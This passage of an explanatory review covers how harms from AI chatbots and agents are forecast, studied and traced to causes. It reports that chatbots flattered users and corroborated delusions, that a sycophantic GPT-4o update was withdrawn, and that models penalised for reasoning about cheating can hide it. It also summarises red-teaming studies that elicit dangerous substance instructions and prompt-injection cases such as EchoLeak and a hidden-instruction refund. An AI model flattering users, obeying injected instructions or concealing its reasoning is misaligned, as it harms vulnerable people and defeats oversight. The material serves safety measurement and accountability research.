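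Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model generated 100,000 prompts for each substance. For most experiments, the researchers calculated the probability that a Claude model would reply with one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than sampling replies. They then used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

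The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when extrapolating from 900 prompts to 90,000. They were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

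In a smaller experiment with sampled replies, the researchers forecast whether any prompt would elicit harmful information in more than half of attempts. They were right 75 percent of the time.

The method assumes that test prompts come from the same distribution as prompts in real use, which is doubtful when attackers adapt to the model. It also assumes that the pattern among the highest test scores continues among rarer prompts. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for deployments at most 1,000 times the size of the test. Going from a million conversations to several billion would be a similar jump, but it would be too expensive for anyone to check that forecast in advance.

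Measuring small elicitation probabilities by ordinary sampling takes many samples. Angell and colleagues reduce the number by sampling from a version of the model they altered to be less safe. If the altered model gives a certain harmful reply 1,000 times as often as the original, they count each such reply as one thousandth of a reply. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from ordinary sampling. The method requires access to the model's weights, and they tested it only on single questions.

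Their results also show that testing only one reply per prompt can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when asked once. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

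Angell and colleagues then used the estimates for 30 percent of their reworded requests to accurately predict the worst cases in the other 70 percent. The test was easy because the second group was only about twice as large as the first, and the random split put versions of the same requests in both.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, gave Jones and colleagues' method a harder test, using real prompts that WildChat had marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models they tried. In an example chosen to illustrate a large error, their forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was about 60 times too low.

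The difference in prompts probably explains much of the disagreement. For each substance, Jones and colleagues generated all their prompts with one model and one instruction, so the prompts missing from a test were likely to resemble those in it. Real users' prompts vary more. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the forecast can be far too low when the test lacks a rare kind of prompt. If the model's scores on common prompts are a poor guide to its scores on rare ones, no formula based on the common prompts can forecast failures on the rare ones.

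To fix this, they trained the model to reduce the forecast's error, repeatedly splitting a large set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut it by a factor of 3.2. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

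Training against a risk measure can also make the measure unreliable. The password score covered only the start of each reply, so a model could have improved its score by leaking the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in one version of the game by sampling 8,064 longer replies. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none.

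## Incident reports and population studies of deployed systems

To find out how often harmful replies injure someone, researchers have to study the people who use a system. They can collect cases of harm, or compare people who use AI with people who don't or with people who use a different version.

### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of AI failures and harms, curated by the Responsible AI Collaborative. A record combines published reports of an incident with details such as the sector, place, date, severity and how the problem was discovered. A recent snapshot contained 1,365 records.

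Nobody can turn that count into a rate. The number of records is roughly N × r × d, where N is the number of uses, r is the chance that a use causes harm, and d is the chance that the harm gets into the database. The database measures none of these, so if the number of records doubles, any of the three may have doubled. The value of d also varies enormously between harms. A death after months of conversation with a chatbot may make national news, but a thousand cases of slightly worsened depression will not.

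It is also unclear what counts as one incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that groups news articles into incidents. One entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), covers a Danish study of psychiatric patients. The AI-generated explanation for classifying the study as an incident is that chatbot use "has directly led to" worse mental health and even suicides.

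The Danish researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients and found 38 whose illness seemed to have worsened because of chatbots, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. They stressed that this did not document a causal relationship, and they also found patients who used chatbots in ways that may have helped them. The monitor was less careful and treated the 38 uncertain cases as a single case in which the harm was certain.

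### Mandatory reports

Developers may know about harms that never reach the news, so a duty to report could reveal some of them. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health or property, and violations of fundamental rights. They normally have 15 days to report, and less after a death. This duty will have little effect until the postponed high-risk rules apply. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

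The man's injury in the example might qualify, because the Act's definition includes serious harm to one person's health, even if the system caused it only indirectly. But the provider would first have to hear about the injury. Under Article 73, the duty to report also depends on whether the provider finds a causal link between the system and the injury, or a reasonable likelihood of one, which is hard to establish.

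The American laws require less reporting. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover "critical safety incidents", such as harm from a catastrophic risk, or a loss of control over a model that injures someone. The man's injury would almost certainly not qualify. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life, and New York gives them 72 hours.

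Another California law, SB 243, is closer to his case. As enacted in 2025, it requires operators of companion chatbots to report every year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to a crisis service. These reports will count referrals rather than injuries. None of these laws requires developers to report how many people used the system without being harmed, so even full compliance would not provide enough data to calculate a rate of harm.

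### What 480 incidents show about monitoring

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for signs of such duties in 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, after excluding scams, deliberate misuse, misinformation and copyright disputes. They searched automatically, mainly by keyword, for evidence of compliance with provisions of the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary framework from NIST, the US standards agency.

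In 77.1 percent of the incidents, there was no evidence of the monitoring after release that the AI Act requires. Of the serious incidents that the Act would require organisations to report, 82.9 percent showed no evidence of a report. In 57.5 percent of all incidents, someone recalled, suspended or withdrew the system, but usually only after the harm had occurred. Organisations' own monitoring detected 24 of the 480 incidents. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits exposed the rest.

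These percentages mostly measure what got into public reports. A journalist covering a wrongful arrest has little reason to mention the vendor's monitoring plan. The percentages also can't show how often companies broke the AI Act, since its high-risk rules do not apply yet.

Mumtaz and colleagues put most weight on their finding that 87.5 percent of the 24 incidents detected by internal monitoring showed at least partial compliance with the AI Act's monitoring duty, compared with 5.3 percent of the other incidents. They acknowledge that companies with good monitoring may be better run in general, and that the database probably misses problems that companies find and fix quietly. The comparison is also partly circular, because the researchers used how an incident came to light as part of their evidence of monitoring. They have not yet checked the automated coding against expert judgement.

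The finding that outsiders expose most publicly known incidents is more believable, though a public database would tend to show that anyway.

### Case reports, health records and usage statistics

Incident records can suggest that an AI system causes a kind of harm, but establishing general causation requires a comparison. Researchers have tried hardest to make that comparison for chatbots and mental health.

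The first evidence came from reports on single patients. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. The conversations show how a chatbot could worsen a substance-induced episode, but nobody can observe how the same man would have fared on the same substances without a chatbot.

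*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 accounts of harm, 95 from users and 90 from people who knew a user. Delusions appear in 102 of the accounts, suicidal thoughts in 11 and deaths by suicide in four. Because the survey asked about harm, even a large number of accounts can't show how often chatbots cause it, or how often the same people would have become ill anyway.

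Health records at least provide a denominator for calculating how often harm is recorded. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at an American medical centre. The notes of 28 patients (0.013 percent) described chatbot use that made psychosis worse. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned harmless AI use.

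Bergson and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable early in the illness. Another possibility is that clinicians ask new patients more questions about their recent lives. The total will be too low if clinicians didn't ask about chatbots, and too high if they blamed a chatbot for an episode that would have run the same course without it.

Developers can see far more conversations, but not what happens to the people in them. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 0.07 percent of that total would be 350,000 people. Bengio and colleagues cite another OpenAI figure, that 0.15 percent of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

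Bergson and colleagues seem wrong to say that their 0.013 percent converges with OpenAI's 0.07 percent, because theirs is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years and OpenAI's is a share of all users in one week. OpenAI's figure also doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, because any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many users in crisis, even if it is harmless.

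### Surveys and the problem of distress

For *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 adults in the spring of 2025. Among those who used AI at least daily, 32.0 percent had at least moderate symptoms of depression, compared with 25.9 percent of everyone else. After adjustment for age, income, education and other characteristics, daily users had 1.29 times the odds of such symptoms (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 1.46). Social media use did not explain the difference. Personal use of AI predicted more symptoms, but use for work or school did not.

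Perlis and colleagues write that their results are equally consistent with AI use causing depression, with depression causing AI use (reverse causation), and with neither causing the other. For example, the results could be confounded by something like job loss, which might lead to both depression and heavy chatbot use.

Both are plausible, because people in distress seek out chatbots. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports on a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for help with their mental health. Among users with severe psychological distress, almost half had.

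An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on anyone, but distressed people use it more:

| | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| Share in severe distress | 10% | 40% |
| Injuries per 10,000 distressed people | 10 | 10 |
| Injuries per 10,000 other people | 1 | 1 |
| Injuries per 10,000 users overall | 1.9 | 4.6 |

Heavy users suffer 2.4 times as many injuries as light users, although the chatbot causes none of them. Researchers could remove this false effect by comparing people who were equally distressed before they started using the chatbot, but they can't reliably identify those people from a single survey.

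Some surveys find no association, or a favourable one. *Beyond Frequency*, a study of Chinese university students, found that how often they used AI did not predict depressive symptoms. Students who used it to search for information had slightly fewer symptoms, and those who used it for chat or companionship had slightly more. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that older people in Guangzhou who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who didn't, although more dependent users were lonelier than less dependent ones. These surveys have the same weakness as the American one, so they are no better evidence of safety than it is of harm.

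### Following users over time

Surveying the same people repeatedly can help separate cause from effect. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When they measured loneliness with one question about emotional isolation, increases in social chatbot use predicted increases in loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, they found only the reverse, that people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. They called the analysis exploratory and urged caution.

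In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Chatbot use at the start did not directly predict later well-being. But people who used chatbots more intensively at the start tended to still be heavier users a year later, and heavier users at that point had lower well-being and spent less time with other people.

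Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that chatbots displace human company. But the second survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being at the same time, so people who had become unhappy for other reasons might have withdrawn from their friends and talked to a chatbot instead. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants missed the second survey, and they may have differed from those who stayed.

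### Randomised trials

A trial can avoid confounding by distress because chance decides who uses the chatbot. In August 2026, *Optimising for Flourishing* noted how little research compared using a chatbot with not using one. A trial published that November, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), comes close to that comparison. It randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, with software blocking more than thirty assistants.

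The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations (p = 0.03). If the groups had started out equally lonely, a random member of the 14-day group would have been less lonely than a random member of the one-day group about 53 percent of the time, instead of 50. The 14-day group also reported more contact with other people. Its emotional state and general psychological well-being did not change significantly. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said that without it they asked friends or colleagues for help.

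The participants knew which group they were in, which could have affected their behaviour and their answers. In a survey two weeks after the trial, the groups differed in loneliness by 0.16 standard deviations, but 76 percent of the 14-day group answered it, compared with 66 percent of the other group. If lonelier people in the 14-day group were less likely to answer, the apparent lasting effect could be due to who responded.

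Other trials gave people different chatbots or tasks. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four.

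An earlier version of the study reported that voice chatbots reduced loneliness and dependence. Fang and colleagues wrote that this analysis controlled for daily use, which depended partly on the assigned chatbot. People spent 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the more expressive voice. Adjusting for something the treatment changes can undo the benefit of random assignment. The worse results among heavy users are open to the same objection as the surveys, because people weren't randomly assigned an amount of use. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who had used AI for more time each day didn't benefit more from giving it up, which is some evidence that harm doesn't simply increase with use.

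*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks with a companion chatbot to three weeks of word games and found no significant effect on loneliness or social health.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a model's internal activity to increase or reduce its relationship-seeking behaviour towards users. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. Compared with the relationship-avoiding versions, the relationship-seeking ones increased distress about separation from the AI by 6 points on a 100-point scale.

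These versions made no difference to emotional health, which the researchers measured through depression, anxiety and general well-being. The 95 percent interval ran from -0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a tiny average effect over four weeks but doesn't rule out large effects on a few people.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for signs of dependence, meaning that a person became sadder to end conversations while liking the AI less. They estimated that relationship-seeking AI produced this pattern in one extra person for every 23 exposed, and in one for every 11 when combined with emotional conversations. This pattern is an early warning sign and isn't enough to diagnose dependence.

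Because these trials compare one version of a chatbot with another, they suit negligence claims better than trials of abstinence do. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) is the most relevant to a plaintiff who says that a chatbot was too flattering. People randomly assigned to a sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real social interactions than people assigned to a less sycophantic one. In another experiment, 54.6 percent of 500 people preferred to keep talking to a sycophantic chatbot rather than a neutral or challenging one, which helps explain why users' approval was a poor guide to the GPT-4o update.

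Some chatbots appear to help. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled ten studies with 1,301 participants and found that therapy chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.17 to 0.62). Eight studies showed no significant effect on anxiety. The benefit may depend on the setting. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention*, a small London trial with 76 patients waiting for treatment, found that depression changed by nearly the same amount with a chatbot as without it. Therapy chatbots follow a set method of treatment, so we can infer little from these results about general-purpose chatbots. The results do make it unlikely that using a chatbot is always bad for depressed people.

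### Relative risk and the probability of causation

Even if chatbots do cause a certain injury, a court would still need to know whether one caused this man's. The relative risk, RR, is the rate of injury among exposed people divided by the rate among comparable unexposed people. For every RR injuries among the exposed, one would have happened anyway and RR − 1 are extra. The probability that the exposure caused a randomly chosen exposed person's injury is therefore

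(RR − 1) / RR

A relative risk of 1.5 gives a probability of causation of 33 percent, 2 gives 50 percent and 3 gives 67 percent. The civil standard of proof requires more than 50 percent, so this probability is enough by itself only if the relative risk is above 2. In the opening example, with 14 injuries instead of 10, the relative risk was 1.4 and the probability was 29 percent.

The formula depends on four assumptions:

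- The relative risk measures the effect of the exposure and not confounding, reverse causation or chance.
- The exposure never prevents the injury in anyone.
- It adds injuries, and does not merely bring forward ones that would have happened later.
- The injured person is typical of the exposed people in the study.

The formula understates the probability if the exposure helps some people. If 10 in every 10,000 people would be injured without a chatbot, and the chatbot prevents four of those injuries but causes seven others, 13 people are injured with it. The relative risk is then 1.3, and the formula gives 23 percent. Yet the chatbot caused seven of the 13 injuries, or 54 percent, which would satisfy a court. This could easily happen with a technology that comforts some users and harms others.

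The formula also understates causation when a chatbot hastens an injury. If a chatbot causes a man to have a breakdown this year that he would otherwise have had next year, a five-year study will count no extra breakdowns and the formula will give zero, even though he lost a year of health.

Confounding can push the figure in the other direction. In the table of light and heavy users, the relative risk of 2.4 gives a probability of 59 percent for a chatbot that had no effect. The formula can also overstate the probability for an unusual person. A relative risk of 3 that comes mainly from people who talk to a chatbot all night doesn't apply to someone who used it for ten minutes a week. Evidence about the individual can move the figure either way. A log in which the chatbot endorses the man's plan would raise it, and an earlier attempt with no chatbot involved would probably lower it.

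The existing studies imply low probabilities of causation, even on generous assumptions. Depression was common in the survey by Perlis and colleagues, so their odds ratio of 1.29 corresponds to a relative risk of about 1.2. If the whole increase in risk were causal, the probability of causation would be about 17 percent. For relationship-seeking AI combined with emotional conversations, the estimates by Kirk and colleagues imply a relative risk of about 1.5 and a probability of about 34 percent. Neither study measured an injury like the man's.

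### Whether general causation is established

Showing that an AI system can cause a harm does not always require a population study. If a driverless car steers into a pedestrian, the mechanism is plain, and no court would doubt that the car could cause the injury.

General causation has not been established between chatbots and serious mental illness or suicide. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of language models, concludes that the evidence can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Another review, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, says that dependence and the displacement of human contact have been documented in some groups, but that the causal effect across the population has not yet been quantified. A few short trials support some milder effects, including more attachment to the AI, slightly more loneliness and less satisfaction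 with other people. Courts would rarely compensate anyone for such effects.

The lack of proof of harm is weak evidence of safety, because none of these trials was nearly large enough to detect a rare injury. Researchers would need about 117,000 distressed users in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 14 injuries per 10,000. No ethics committee would approve that trial for a chatbot suspected of encouraging self-harm.

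## Reconstructing a single incident from logs, replays and model internals

Population studies produce averages, but a court hearing the man's claim has to decide what happened in one case. An investigator can break that problem into four questions:

1. Which system produced the harmful output?
2. Which step went wrong?
3. Which design or training choice made that step likely?
4. Did the output change what happened in the world?

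In the man's case, the step that went wrong is easy to find, because the log shows the reply that treated his plan as reasonable. It is much harder to show that the reply changed what he did. If an AI agent wrongly refunds a customer, it is clear that the agent caused the loss, because the refund is itself the loss, but the mistake behind it may be many steps earlier and hard to find.

### The records an investigation needs

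*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training, scaffolding and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). Contextual factors come from the task, tools and information the agent encountered. "Cognitive errors" are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, and the term doesn't imply that an agent thinks like a person.

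To tell these causes apart, investigators need three kinds of record:

- activity logs, with everything that went into and came out of the model and its scaffolding, including any written reasoning
- system records, with the exact version, the settings, and a log of changes to training data, training methods and scaffolding
- tool records, with what each tool returned, its state before and after, and any personal data it had stored

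EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, meant an attacker could extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public advisories describe the attack, but they don't give outsiders enough information to tell whether Copilot failed to detect that the instructions were malicious or detected this and followed them anyway.

AI companies also delete records. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for none of this data to be stored. The man's own copy of the conversation wouldn't include the system prompt, the chatbot's hidden reasoning or the scores that any safety classifier gave his messages.

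### Which system produced the output

A product's name doesn't identify which version of the system a person used. GPT-4o on 27 April 2025 was a different version from GPT-4o a week later, because OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update in between.

OpenAI announced that withdrawal, but developers can also make silent updates, which change a system's behaviour without public notice. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. None published enough information for an outsider to check that the model now answering requests is the one the company evaluated for safety. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. Seven of the nine also ran a chatbot, and none of those seven disclosed which dated model version it used.

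The study measured public disclosure, so developers may have much better records internally. If so, the man could learn the version from the developer, but he couldn't check the answer independently. Better identification is technically possible. Replicate, which hosts models, labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so a customer who noted the code can later confirm that the model hasn't changed.

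Outsiders can also detect some changes to a model statistically. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly requested a single token and tracked the probabilities the model assigned, which was enough to detect a single step of additional training. But this only works if someone was monitoring the model before the incident, and detecting a change doesn't establish that it made the model more dangerous.

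### Which step went wrong

When agents take dozens of steps or pass work to each other, a mistake may not be obvious from the log. One agent might misread a number, a second might use it in a calculation, and the error might become visible only in the final answer.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, made this measurable. They call a mistake decisive if the task would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step and everything afterwards also gone correctly. If several mistakes qualify, they choose the earliest. This test resembles but-for causation but is easier to satisfy, because a court would consider what would probably have happened after the correction, including any later mistakes.

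The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failures from 127 teams of agents. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels. The best automated methods correctly identified the responsible agent 53.5 percent of the time and the decisive step only 14.2 percent of the time.

Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply prompted several of them to find the step. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, used a more elaborate method. A model maps how each step used the results of earlier ones, traces suspicious steps backwards and forwards, and then chooses the decisive one. Their results are among the best published in 2026:

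| Method and test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Best methods of 2025, Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, simple prompt, short Who&When logs | 65.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, simple prompt, long Who&When logs | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| DeFA, Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| DeFA, Who&When Pro | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Who&When Pro is a newer benchmark in which the cause of each failure is known. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reports that the benchmark's makers produced 12,326 labels by replaying the start of a recorded run exactly and then injecting one error.

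The high scores on Who&When Pro seem to be due more to the benchmark than to the method. When Deng and colleagues gave one model the whole log and a simple prompt, it found the right step 17.9 percent of the time on Who&When and 69.7 percent on a sample from Who&When Pro. Injected errors, like those in Who&When Pro, are probably easier to spot than natural ones, so accuracy in a real investigation is likely to be closer to the scores on Who&When.

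Some of the labels are also doubtful. In one Who&When failure, the labeled cause is an agent that couldn't open some documents. *AgentRx* (2026) points out that the team recovered from this, and instead attributes the failure to a later step in which another agent saved a file in the wrong place.

Even a rule that ignores the log can score highly. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied agents in a simulated customer service job. A rule that always blamed the last step matched the label 67 to 96 percent of the time. Most of these agents had given up before finishing, and by convention the step where an agent gives up is then labeled as the point of failure. Replay confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and the last-step rule did little better than chance on failures of that kind.

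Better records help more than reruns. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failures with complete records and working copies of the systems. With only the agents' outputs, an automated investigator identified the step responsible for the failure 17 percent of the time and the agent responsible 54 percent of the time. Adding the agents' inputs and a description of the system raised these figures to 30 and 66 percent. Rerunning the system from suspected steps raised step accuracy only to 33 percent. They estimated that nobody could reliably attribute at least 21 percent of the Who&When failures from outputs alone.

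An automated verdict that is right about half the time is a useful lead for an investigator, but a court would need other evidence.

### Replaying the incident

A replay reruns the same model, or a modified one, on the recorded inputs of an incident. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that investigators need replays because they can't tell from a log alone whether something caused the failure or only happened alongside it. They want investigators to restore the system to an earlier state, change only the suspected cause in the history the agent sees, and let the system continue.

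*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a similar tool. In Shah's example, a support agent reads a message with a hidden instruction, decides to give a refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. For each step, the tool keeps everything before it unchanged, has the model decide again many times, and measures how often the run still ends badly. An investigator can also use the tool to replace an action, a tool's response, the earlier history or the model itself.

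This can wrongly implicate harmless early steps. If the agent redoes its first step, it also redoes every later one, including the decision to refund, which may turn out differently. Shah therefore blames the last step at which redoing the decision still has a statistically clear effect on the outcome.

Shah tested the tool on artificial systems with planted causes. In a three-step system whose second step determined the outcome, the tool identified that step. Another system failed only when two particular steps both went wrong. Testing one step at a time assigns the full blame to each, because correcting either would have prevented the failure. The tool can also calculate Shapley values, which average each step's contribution over every combination of the other steps. The tool assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two faulty steps and about zero to the irrelevant step. Under the but-for test both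 faulty steps are causes, so the shares would matter mainly for dividing damages.

These tests show that the calculation works on simple systems, but a real incident is much messier.

Replay can also measure the effect of a long history. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment by Liu and colleagues with models in repeated social dilemmas. When the researchers replaced much of the history with an invented record of cooperation, one model's cooperation rose from 6.9 to 97.4 percent. Investigators could similarly keep the man's last message and replace the weeks of conversation before it, to test whether they made the harmful reply more likely.

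### Why a replay may not match the original

Chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, and their replies can vary even when the operator turns the randomness off. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 identical requests to a Qwen model produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

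The replies differed because server load changes how many requests the server processes together, which affects the order in which it adds numbers and therefore the rounding. After the lab fixed the order, all 1,000 replies were identical, but a separate speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that can also repeat randomly chosen words if someone recorded the seed, the number that starts the random sequence. The software ran about 34 percent slower on average.

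Reproducing a reply exactly in a replay would be strong evidence of which version produced it. An exact match matters less for showing why the reply was likely, because investigators can replay two versions many times and compare how often each misbehaves.

A more serious problem is restoring the wrong state without noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state five times. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The saved files had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring that position made every copy match the original. Replays can therefore agree with one another without matching the incident. However, the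 differences didn't change the final result of any task, and the experiment didn't use a language model, so it is unclear how much such errors would matter in practice.

If the developer has silently replaced the version the man used, a replay tests a different model. Even with the original weights, a new system prompt or safety classifier could change the reply.

A chatbot that stores facts about its users may also answer the same message differently once those facts change, and the man may have kept using it after that night. Web pages and search results change too. Repeating an agent's actions with real tools could issue a second refund. Shah's demonstrations use imitation tools that give reproducible results.

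Investigators also need to preserve a record of where each statement came from. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues that moved identical false claims from a model's own reasoning into messages from users, tools or memory. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims rose by 23 to 93 percentage points.

### Tracing the fault to training or design

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) divides the human choices behind an AI output into five layers: the training objective, the training itself, deployment, the user's prompt and oversight after release. This helps identify who might be responsible, but not which choice caused the harm. Hilbert says the law still has gaps, including how to prove fault inside an opaque model.

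The effects of some design choices are easy to test. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began mentioning alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues quote the company's explanation that someone had changed the system prompt to direct a specific response on a political topic. An investigator with both prompts could test whether the change caused the behavior by replaying the same conversations with each.

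Training choices are harder to test. Training-data attribution estimates how much particular training examples contributed to an output. The most direct method is to retrain the model without those examples and compare the two models' behaviour. Retraining a large model takes so much compute that researchers approximate the effect instead.

A good way to test such an approximation would be to introduce a known cause of bad behavior. Researchers could add 500 conversations that endorse reckless plans to a model's training data, confirm that a copy trained without them behaves better, and check whether the approximation identifies those 500 conversations as the cause.

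Even an accurate method can mislead if it considers one training example at a time. If 500 training conversations all teach the same habit, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so none is a but-for cause by itself, even though removing all of them might eliminate the habit.

The GPT-4o update raised a similar difficulty, because OpenAI suspected that several changes had acted together. Testing every combination of three changes takes eight versions of the model. But a user harmed by the update might not need to separate the changes, because comparing the model before and after the update would show their combined effect.

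Interpretability research looks for causes in a model's internal activity. Zheng and colleagues used the experts' labels to train simple classifiers, called probes, on the activity of small models as they processed Who&When logs. On short logs, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters found the decisive step 14 percent of the time with the best prompt, while a probe found it 48 percent of the time.

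The probe shows only that the information was present. In a second experiment, the researchers identified the step that certain parts of the model attended to most and passed that signal to the parts that write the answer, which raised the model's own accuracy to 30 percent. This is better causal evidence because the intervention changed the output. But both experiments studied the model that read the log, not the agents that failed, and measured accuracy against experts' judgements of the cause.

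Naagarajan and Streif measured how far a failing agent's activity departed from activity in successful runs. A random failed run scored higher on this measure than a random successful one 79 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for a score based on the length of the log. For failures with no surface sign of trouble, the figure was only 62 percent. A company could use the measure to find failures to investigate, but not to explain them.

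To show that some internal activity caused a reply, investigators would have to alter that activity and replay the conversation. The British trial of relationship-seeking chatbots showed that researchers can change a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. Investigators would also have to show that the activity was present when the chatbot wrote the harmful reply, which requires the original weights and inputs.

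A model's written reasoning is much easier to examine. But Ezell and colleagues warn that it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer, and that penalising models for reasoning about cheating can lead them to hide it.

Grozdanovski argues in *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives* that a fair trial needs an explanation of how the AI system reached its harmful output, as well as evidence of whether the developer followed the rules. Such an explanation would help both sides, though the but-for test doesn't always require one. If a harmful reply nearly disappears when investigators add a safeguard, they have good evidence that the safeguard's absence mattered, just as a clinical trial can show that a drug works before anyone knows how.

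### From a missing safeguard to an injury

Suppose investigators have the exact version of the chatbot that the man used and everything it received that night. They replay the conversation 100 times up to the harmful reply, and the chatbot gives a harmful reply 40 times. They then add a safeguard that the man says the developer should have used, and the number falls to 4. The share of harmful replies attributable to the missing safeguard is

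(40 − 4) / 40 = 90%

This is the probability-of-causation formula with a relative risk of 10.

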